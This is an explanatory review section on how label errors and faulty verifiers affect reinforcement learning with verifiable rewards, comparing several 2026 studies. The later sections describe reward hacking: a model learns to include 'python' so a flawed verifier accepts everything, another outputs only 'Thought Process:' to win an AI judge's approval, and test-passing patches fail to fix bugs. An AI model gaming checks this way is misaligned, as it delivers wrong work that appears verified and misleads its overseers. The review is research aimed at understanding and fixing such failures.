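In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the "wrong" answers that Shao and colleagues had used as labels. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro look for further valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with the longer lists, and checked samples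 by hand. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels gave lower scores than clean training, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another contest. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between true and wrong labels on MATH-500 was only 5 points. Correct labels mixed in with the wrong ones therefore seem to have made the damage look smaller in that experiment, and most of the remaining gain may come from learning the format.

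The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over the tests. Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms that might be less affected by errors. With half the labels wrong, none consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One of them corrects the rewards using the error rate, which Zhu and Kang supplied, but it assumes that errors are random, whereas these wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes. The model could easily reproduce them, and it earned more than twice as much reward as on the clean data.

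Artificial errors may differ from the ones people make, so Zhu and Kang repeated the test with database queries. BIRD is a public dataset of questions in ordinary English, each with a query that is supposed to retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and found mistakes in 372, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The test questions also came from a corrected set, so errors in the test don't explain the difference.

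### Where models tolerate errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested a different kind of error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python problems. In some groups of answers, they reversed every test result, so passes became failures and failures became passes. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 point of its score after training without reversals. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

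There is a simple reason why the model coped so well. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

At $f = 0.3$, the average push is still in the right direction and 40% as strong as with clean rewards. The theory of Rad and colleagues gives the same factor, since here $J = 1-2f$. The program also generated errors anew each time a problem came up, so they could average out over several passes through the data. Errors in an answer key don't average out this way, because the key rewards the same wrong answer on every pass.

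Plesner and colleagues caution that at a 20% error rate, the statistical uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 when no results were reversed. The researchers also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, but training with a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.704. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made.

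Rahman and colleagues, whose training on eight maths problems was discussed earlier, provide stronger evidence that models tolerate errors, because their wrong labels stayed wrong throughout training. They replaced some of the correct answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most of their tests, making 30% of the labels wrong did little harm. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% were wrong. But Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and connections), got worse once 50% were wrong.

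These wrong labels resemble those of Zhu and Kang, so the two studies disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. A loss of a few points can seem robust to someone who expected a collapse but damaging to someone who wants the best model. Rahman and colleagues also relied on an answer key to identify the model's mistakes, so some of the labels they counted as wrong may have been right.

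The difference between the models seems to come from what they learned before reinforcement learning. Llama fitted the wrong labels about as readily as the right ones. After the same extra training that had helped it learn from eight problems, a Llama model could improve even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

A model can improve even when most of its labels are wrong, because the problems with correct keys improve its general method, which helps with the other problems too. For a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so $J$ can't be positive. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the model never gives the answer in the key, its attempts earn no reward and it learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. In the paper's experiments with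 half the labels wrong, accuracy on both sets of problems rose together at first, but accuracy on the problems with wrong labels later fell behind.

Wasted problems also hurt performance. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 maths problems, some labelled with answers it would never produce. Its average score on six tests was 44.5 with 10% of such labels and 36.1 with 50%. The researchers then used the model's own answers to correct the labels. If its most common answer to a problem stayed the same over time and became more frequent, that answer replaced the label. This raised the score at 50% to 44.9, almost completely repairing the damage.

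Training without any correct labels worked much less well. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for being confident in its answer, performance collapsed in every setting. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers helped only models with specialised mathematical pretraining. Another model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time. The earlier methods for letting a model label its own examples were more successful, probably because they mostly set the labels before training. In these experiments, the model could raise its reward just by changing how it answered.

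### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their reading, the claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough concerns random reversals, while the claim that noisy data is destructive concerns labels that follow the model's own mistakes. The table compares some of the results.

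| Error | Model and task | Loss compared with clean rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reversal of 30% of groups | Qwen3 8B, Python | About 2 points | Plesner and colleagues |
| Random reversal for 40% of problems | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | About 4 points | Gupta and Joshi |
| The model's own mistakes as 10% of labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 1.5 points | Zhu and Kang |
| The model's own mistakes as all the labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 9.8 points | Zhu and Kang |
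| Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Five models, database queries | 5.7–12.1 points | Zhu and Kang |
| Verifier accepts any answer containing "python" | Arithmetic tasks | 85 points | Gupta and Joshi |

The error in the last row can be very rare at the start. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and uses the word "python" in 1% of its answers, right or wrong. The verifier accepts only about 1% of wrong answers, and $J$ is 0.99. But answers with the word always earn the reward, while other answers earn it 60% of the time, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything, $J$ is zero and the reward no longer favours right answers. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the word earned a false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit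 it.

Measuring a fixed error rate before training would not have predicted this. It also happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. In one study in the review, an AI judge tended to approve answers with certain stock openings, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:".

The kind of error a verifier tends to make depends on the task. When programs compare maths answers with a key, their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. AI judges and code tests are more likely to accept wrong answers, which is usually the worse mistake. The effect of errors also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of problems had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

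Gupta and Joshi's distinction fits most of the evidence, but that evidence covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Many of those 44, including the study behind the 40% result in the table, tested it on MATH-500 or similar benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found signs that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had memorised some of those benchmark questions as well.

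### Faulty tests for real software

These errors also occur outside artificial experiments. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a model writes a patch for each bug, and a set of tests checks whether the patch works. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

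The tests also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a program searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, and for at least 25% of those in R2E-Gym, a similar collection. The program was looking for weaknesses, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary wrong patch would pass. But reinforcement learning also searches for whatever earns a reward, so a model trained with tests like these could learn to write patches that pass without fixing the bug. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had trained agents on such tasks to measure how often this happens.

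Weak tests are sometimes harmless. In one study of small Python problems, tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems. The model apparently found no way to exploit the tests in 800 training steps.

Faulty tests can be cheap to fix. In that study, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. Another team's automatic procedure repaired nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. But tests written by language models also need checking, because when models wrote replacement tests for the software tasks, 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the known correct patch.
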